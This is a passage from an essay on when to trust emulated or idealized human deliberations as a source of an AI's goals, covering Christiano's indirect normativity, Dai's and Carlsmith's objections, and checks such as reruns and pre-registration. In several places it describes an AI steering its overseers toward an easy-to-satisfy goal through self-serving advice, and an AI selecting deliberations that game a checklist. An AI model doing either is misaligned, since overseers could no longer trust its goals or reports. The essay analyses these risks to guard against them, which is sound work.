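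The experiment also shows how hard it is to classify a change of mind even when the cause is known. The chatbot argued for leniency by citing pressures on the wrongdoer and ways to put things right, and for strictness by citing irreversible harm and the duties that come with a role. All of these can be good reasons. The chatbot manipulated participants by choosing which ones to mention, and a participant who weighed them carefully would show most of the signs of learning that Sharma and colleagues list. The comparison with small talk doesn't help classify the change, because a balanced discussion of the same act might also have moved people towards the middle.

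Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which gives one possible clue to whether their moral views had really changed. These ratings mostly stayed the same, although people who had become stricter did want more punishment two weeks later. If people had really come to see an act as less wrong, one might expect them to want a milder punishment too. Teng and colleagues suggest instead that the ratings mostly held steady because the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and punishment is a separate judgement. An outsider could still look for such gaps in the settlement. If the settlers say that promises to the dead bind as strongly as any others, but shun only those neighbours who cheat the living, they may have learned to say this without coming to believe it.

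## When should the output of an emulated deliberation be trusted?

An emulated deliberation is the predicted or simulated reflection of people in a hypothetical setting, so its members are a closed group by design. An outsider who is unsure about the settlers can usually leave them alone, but an AI that follows an emulated deliberation has to act on its conclusions, perhaps on behalf of billions of people who took no part.

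Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version in 2004. Under his *coherent extrapolated volition*, an AI would do what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to think. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what to value instead of a list of values. The definition has roughly four steps:

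1. Collect enough data about one person's brain to pin down a mathematical model of that person, H, which fixes how they would respond to anything they saw or read.
2. Describe an imaginary computer, T, with no limits on speed or memory, and imagine H working at it for as long as they like.
3. Let U be the number that H finally enters. H can use T to work out what the AI does in the real world, so U can be high if H approves of it and low if not.
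4. Build an AI whose goal is to make U as high as possible.

No real machine could run T, but the AI only needs well-founded beliefs about what H would decide. You can be fairly sure that a decent friend wouldn't approve of torture after a thousand years of thought, even if you can't guess what else they would conclude. An AI could avoid torture because it has the same kind of confidence about H.

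Christiano didn't think this was an adequate way to control an AI. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. In his 2012 forum post *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he explains the proposal as a response to a shortage of time. He argues that people threatened by catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time, even if that person is hypothetical.

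### Alone with an unlimited computer

Christiano expects H to begin by creating very pleasant surroundings, and then a community to work with, made up of copies of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The AI's goal would then depend on a society that one person had founded and no outsider could enter.

Readers of the post pointed out many ways this could go wrong. H might grow resentful after ten years in a box and give a bad answer out of spite. H might create an attractive companion and put off the work indefinitely. Small early choices about the surroundings could greatly affect everything that followed. H would also have to organise the community and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own, before anyone had worked out how to do that. Christiano responded to the worry about resentment by saying that H could make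 life comfortable, but comfort would do little about the other problems and might make the procrastination worse.

He also raised the problem that anyone who found themselves at an infinitely powerful computer would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about whether hypothetical people matter. Wei Dai, who has long written about such problems on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that H's community might turn out to have selfish values. It could then tell the AI to benefit the emulated people instead of the real ones. Like the landowning family, the emulated people would be deciding a question in which they had a stake.

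The AI also has a stake in how H defines U, because some definitions would be much easier to satisfy than others. Readers of the post discussed whether the AI could influence H to choose an easy one. H receives no messages from the AI but can simulate it on T, and the simulated AI could give H self-serving advice. One reader suggested that H should never run the AI or take any input from it, but Christiano's proposal leaves that decision to H.

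A precise definition can also be useless in practice. One reader imagined encrypting the brain data so that only a computer with unlimited power could decrypt it. H could still be recovered in principle, so U would be the same number, but a real AI couldn't learn anything about H from the definition. Christiano replied that the AI could use the models that people already have of each other, or ask them. That may work, but the AI would then rely on its understanding of real people, which the mathematics was supposed to make unnecessary.

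### People unlike any real ones

Christiano later revised the proposal, mainly because he doubted an AI could reason about such an abstract definition. He also had a concern that he called more minor but that matters more here. The definition relies on hypothetical people whose lives are very unlike any real person's, and they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

His later version relies on people who live ordinary lives in the real world while AI systems protect them. They say what they want their own future to be like, and they can pass hard questions on to the slightly wiser people they expect to become, who can do the same. Ideally, nobody in this chain could tell their life from a real one, so nobody would think they were hypothetical and had to choose an AI's goal. The AI would only have to predict familiar kinds of people in familiar surroundings.

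Dai doubted that the surroundings would stay familiar. A long chain might end with someone in a strange and improbable future, where the AI's predictions would be poor. That person would also be busy with their own life, and if the AI copied them into a virtual room to ask for advice, they would know their situation was artificial. Christiano answered that each person would only need to say what they wanted for their own future, without judging a very different world.

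He also admitted a difficulty he didn't know how to solve. Someone late in the chain may realise that an early step was a mistake. If they report it, the AI will choose a different path and they will never exist, so they have a reason to say that all is well. A settler who concluded that the family's school had misled everyone could say so and survive, but an emulated person could lose everything by leaving the group or admitting its errors.

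### Does good reasoning need competition?

Christiano has also explained why people might want to deliberate in isolation. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win fights and attract followers. If AI systems competed on behalf of two rivals, Alice and Bob, the two could take their time deciding what they wanted, and their conclusions wouldn't depend on who was winning. He calls this decoupling deliberation from competition. He accepts that this has a drawback, since competition also weeds out bad habits of thought. He finds it a little frightening to imagine a world where people can only wait for each other to abandon those habits.

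Dai thinks this loss could be enormous. In his reply, he suggests that our present norms of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others or lived better. He also thinks that people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, as they do with clothes. Standards of reasoning could then change like fashions, and without competition nothing would correct them. He estimates that people will lose "easily >50%" of the future's potential value by deliberating badly.

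Christiano's guess is much lower. He expects us to lose 10% of the future's value to easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to hard ones. He thinks competition might halve the losses from easy failures but would do little about the hard ones. On these figures, protecting people from competition would lose only about 5% of the future's value. He thinks most of the easy losses would come from people locking in a bad view before they had a chance to reconsider it.

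Neither of them has much evidence. Dai mentions people in local policy debates who judge arguments by the speaker's race or sex, and friends who became certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen. These examples cover a few years in one country, where plenty of economic and political competition evidently didn't prevent them. Dai could answer that competition corrects errors over generations, as in his Enlightenment example. But that example shows at most that competition spread some useful ways of thinking. Some of the countries that spread them by conquest also traded in slaves, so their success isn't evidence of good moral judgement.

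Christiano sees little empirical support for the idea that permanent backsliding is common, and notes that threats of violence and insecure property play a part in many of the bad cases people describe. A protected group wouldn't face either. But no society has been safe, prosperous and free of competition for centuries, so nobody would have seen permanent backsliding under those conditions even if Dai were right. Dai concedes that he has no direct evidence of permanent backsliding either, because nobody can see the far future.

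Much of their disagreement is about how often people recover. Say a group with good norms of reasoning has a 1% chance of losing them each year. The chance that it has bad norms at a later date then depends on how likely a group with bad norms is to recover in any one year:

| Chance of recovering in a given year | Bad norms after 30 years | Bad norms after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 20% |
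| 0.5% | 24% | 66% |
| None | 26% | 95% |

These figures are invented, but they show why recent history can't settle the dispute. The optimistic and pessimistic cases look fairly similar after thirty years and separate only over centuries. Emulated people could live through those centuries in a short time, so the right-hand column may be the relevant one for them.

An emulated group could keep some of the discipline of competition. Christiano suggests that careful people would look for choices that would make them lose in the outside world and ask whether they endorse those choices anyway. An organiser could also regularly give the group problems with known answers. A falling score would show that its reasoning was getting worse, but a steady score would provide little evidence about its moral judgement.

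### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

Even perfect reasoning norms would not settle which emulation to run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was inclined to accept the popular view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, but he came to doubt that "idealized" picks out one particular person. Suppose you are an altruist, and you know that a certain novel would turn you into an egoist, as it does most readers, though it contains no false statements. It is unclear whether your idealized self would read it, because you would call the change brainwashing beforehand and insight afterwards.

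Saying that the ideal self knows everything doesn't help much. A person who takes in the same books and experiences in a different order may end up with different values, and a being that knew everything might be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants a world full of intricate machines that bounce light around, but he can't explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain. Carlsmith would be tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead. He is in the same position as the outsider, except that the strange letter comes from a version of himself.

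People could choose the conditions for their own idealization, but their present opinions about those conditions conflict and may be mistaken. Letting the idealized self choose them would be circular, and a brainwashed self would approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that choosing an idealization requires a value judgement, and that no hypothetical self has authority over you unless you grant it. He still considers such selves useful advisers, and he trusts them more when he can follow what they are doing. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats coherent extrapolated volition as a precursor of its own approach, declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

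Christiano replied that idealization is still a useful guide if people take it in small steps. They could begin with a version of themselves that they clearly trust more, such as one who isn't distracted by a war. Each version would then choose the next small improvement. He conceded that even the simple early steps involve value judgements, because a person's desires conflict and a step may strengthen some at the expense of others. He also expected the method to lose much of its value once people had fixed their most obvious problems.

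Edelman and colleagues, who also rely on stepwise improvement, point out that nobody can guard against harmful drift without taking a position on which values are better. Local improvements may not be enough, though. Imagine that an emulated settlement starts with a moderate rule about the dead and changes it five times:

| Version | Rule | Why the previous version approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A promise to the dead lapses if keeping it would leave children in need | (the start) |
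| 1 | It lapses only if a panel of neighbours confirms the need | Some heirs had exaggerated |
| 2 | One member of the panel must speak for the dead | Nobody had been putting their side |
| 3 | The panel must be unanimous | A popular heir had twice swayed the majority |
| 4 | The panel may take as long as it likes | Hurried panels had made mistakes |
| 5 | No promise ever lapses, and there are no panels | No panel had released anyone for twenty years, and false hope caused quarrels |

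Every change answers a real complaint, and nobody has lied or threatened anyone. Yet the founders would be appalled by version 5, because it lets children go hungry, which their rule was meant to prevent. If A endorses B and B endorses C, it doesn't follow that A would endorse C.

One obvious safeguard is to ask the founders directly about the final version, though their rejection would not prove corruption, because honest learning can also lead to conclusions they would reject. Locke, for example, might well have been dismayed to see others extend his argument for toleration to atheists. If, hypothetically, founders would reject the result in 80% of corrupted chains and 40% of sound ones, their rejection would raise the probability of corruption from 20% to only 33%.

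Looking at what happened to the founders' reason would be more informative. Locke excluded atheists because he thought they had no motive to keep their oaths, and later supporters of toleration could answer that by pointing to atheists who kept theirs. In the settlement, nobody argued that hungry children matter less than the founders thought. The concern dropped out of the discussion around version 3. An outsider with a record of every step can look for considerations that disappeared without anyone answering them.

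### Checks that only an emulation allows

Someone who runs an emulation can not only read the record but also save the state of the whole group, restart it, and change one thing at a time. They couldn't intervene like this under Christiano's original definition, because the AI only predicts what H would decide and never runs the deliberation. Shorter deliberations could be run this way on real computers, and could also be used to test an AI's predictions about such groups.

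| Check | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with topics and speakers in a different order | Conclusions that depend on early accidents | Errors that every copy had at the start |
| Rerun with some members removed or replaced | Dependence on one person or faction | Pressure that any mix of members would create |
| Restart from saved checkpoints | When the conclusion became likely | Whether the cause was a good argument |
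| Ask earlier copies to judge later ones | Changes that the starting group would never have accepted | Insights that earlier copies can't yet understand |
| Read full transcripts | Threats, staged agreement and ignored objections | Motives that nobody put into words |

Rerunning the deliberation with the books and experiences in a different order tests Carlsmith's worry that their sequence affects the conclusion. If a conclusion arose in only half of all possible histories, twenty random reruns would all reach it about once in a million tries. Twenty matching runs therefore practically rule out a share as low as one half, although the true share could still be as low as 86%. As with the five villages, any number of matching runs could also come from a mistake that all the copies inherited.

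Changing the membership can help separate an argument's influence from that of the person who made it, which an outsider could never do in the real settlement. Suppose the emulated settlers adopt the strict rule in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 when the landowning family is absent. The family might have pressured people into agreeing, or might have been the only ones to think of a good argument. The organiser could then run the emulation 20 more times without the family and give everyone the family's argument on an unsigned sheet. If the settlers adopt the rule in 17 of those runs, the argument probably persuaded them. If they adopt it in only 5, who was speaking mattered more.

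A similar rerun could test for conformity pressure. The organiser would give every settler a plough and enough food, so that nobody depended on their neighbours' goodwill, and see whether the rule still spread. These tests wouldn't show that the argument was sound, because an unsigned sheet can mislead people as effectively as a chatbot that mentions only one side.

Checkpoints could show when the group turned towards the strict rule. If about 30% of runs restarted from any year before the twelfth end in that rule, and 95% of runs restarted from any later year do, then something in the twelfth year made the difference, and the organiser would know to read that year's meetings. A gradual rise over the whole thirty years would suggest drift, slow learning or slow pressure, and would be much harder to explain.

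Engineers could use saved branches for real communities as well. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends exploring alternative goals in branches separate from the system in use, so that people can compare the likely results before deciding whether to revise their goal. A community could compare the results of prioritizing energy output with those of preserving land, and could reject both. The paper also warns that a branch that matches a model of people's preferences doesn't establish that those people understand themselves.

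Earlier copies of the founders make good judges because each one starts fresh. The organiser could show one copy of the group only the final rule, show a second the rule with the arguments for and against it, and lead a third through the changes one at a time. If only the third accepts the rule, the small steps probably influenced its verdict more than the arguments did. But founders who know that their verdict could erase their successors might be lenient out of pity, so the organiser would have to promise that nobody would suffer for the answer. Running and deleting hundreds of copies would be a serious wrong if emulated people can suffer, and the organiser should weigh that harm when considering any check described here.

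A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a precaution against arguments that are dangerous to hear. Several copies would explore a risky line of thought in a locked room, and a supervising copy would read their conclusion only if all of them passed a lie-detector test on whether they had come across anything harmful. The test would catch copies who knew that something had gone wrong, but not those who had sincerely adopted a corrupt view, as Elsa did in the cult.

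When AI models play the members, even complete transcripts may not show the real reasons for a conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. From the first conversation, the simulated members may also differ from the people they are meant to represent, as most of the agents in the World Values Survey simulation did. An organiser should therefore compare the first checkpoint with the real people before giving any weight to later ones.

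### Choosing which deliberation counts

Organisers who can rerun a deliberation can also keep rerunning it until one run looks good. Suppose they agree on a checklist that includes items such as open dissent, ease of leaving and reasons that outsiders can follow. A sound set-up passes in 90% of runs, and a captured one, whose starting conditions favour some faction, passes in 10%. If an outsider who initially sees a 20% chance of capture learns that a single planned run has passed, that estimate falls to about 3%.

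Now suppose the organisers ran the deliberation twenty times and reported only the best run. A sound set-up would almost certainly produce at least one pass, but so would 88% of captured ones. Hearing about the pass would therefore lower the outsider's suspicion only from 20% to 18%, even though the run itself looks as good as before. An outsider who saw all twenty results could easily tell the two apart, because a captured set-up would typically pass about twice and a sound one about eighteen times.

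This happens because the fault is in the set-up and affects every run. If runs failed independently, the organisers could safely discard the failures, and a run that passed on the twentieth attempt would be as trustworthy as one that passed on the first.

Organisers can also select the run whose conclusion they want. Suppose all twenty runs are honest and pass every check, and eighteen end with a moderate rule about the dead and two with the strict one. An organiser who owns land acquired through deathbed grants publishes only one of the two strict runs. Nobody inside that deliberation pressured or deceived anyone, but the conclusion is still captured, because someone outside the group chose it by choosing which run to publish. The marks described so far can't reveal this, because they all concern what happens inside the group.

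Designers could also adjust the emulated people until they pass the checklist. If it rewards open dissent, designers might keep the personalities that argue in meetings and then vote with everyone else. This would be more thorough than what Jim Jones did before official visits, and the members wouldn't know they were performing. A capable AI searching for a deliberation that scores well and reaches a convenient result could do the same without anyone intending it. The more effort goes into passing a test, the more likely a group is to pass for some reason other than sound reflection.

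Organisers can limit this by publishing every run and by fixing the starting conditions, the number of runs and the rule for combining results before they see any outcome. An independent group could also keep some of the marks secret until the end. Secret marks work only until the designers learn them, so the designers shouldn't then be allowed to adjust the set-up and try again.

### How much to stake on the answer

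How confident an AI needs to be in a conclusion depends on how it would use that conclusion. Suppose acting on a sound conclusion gains 1 unit of value. If acting on a corrupted one loses 1 unit, because people notice the mistake and reverse it, then acting is worthwhile once the conclusion is more likely sound than not. If the mistake is permanent and loses 10 units, the probability that the conclusion is sound has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. An AI could therefore reasonably advise one willing family to keep a promise about a field on evidence far too weak to justify permanently rewriting everyone's property law.

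Christiano's main worry about easy failures is that people will lock in a bad view. He thinks most of the loss would come from this, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, even though he calls such restrictions paternalistic.

Another approach is to rule out some actions whatever the deliberation concludes. *Position* (2026) argues for a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. If idealized people decided that some kindly deception was acceptable, an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would deceive people, whereas one with the floor would not. But the AI with the floor would refuse even if the idealized people were right. The floor also wouldn't stop an AI from enforcing the settlers' rule honestly, competently and predictably while children went hungry. People would need a further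 constraint to prevent that, and they would have to choose it using their present moral views.

If people are already safe from war and uncontrolled AI, waiting for more checks may lose very little of the future's value. Christiano's guess, which assumes such safety and comes from a discussion of how soon humanity would need to settle other star systems, is that each year of delay loses about a billionth of that value. At that rate, a thousand years of reruns would lose about a millionth. His 2012 proposal, however, was for people who weren't safe and therefore wanted to hand the question over before they had time to examine the answer.
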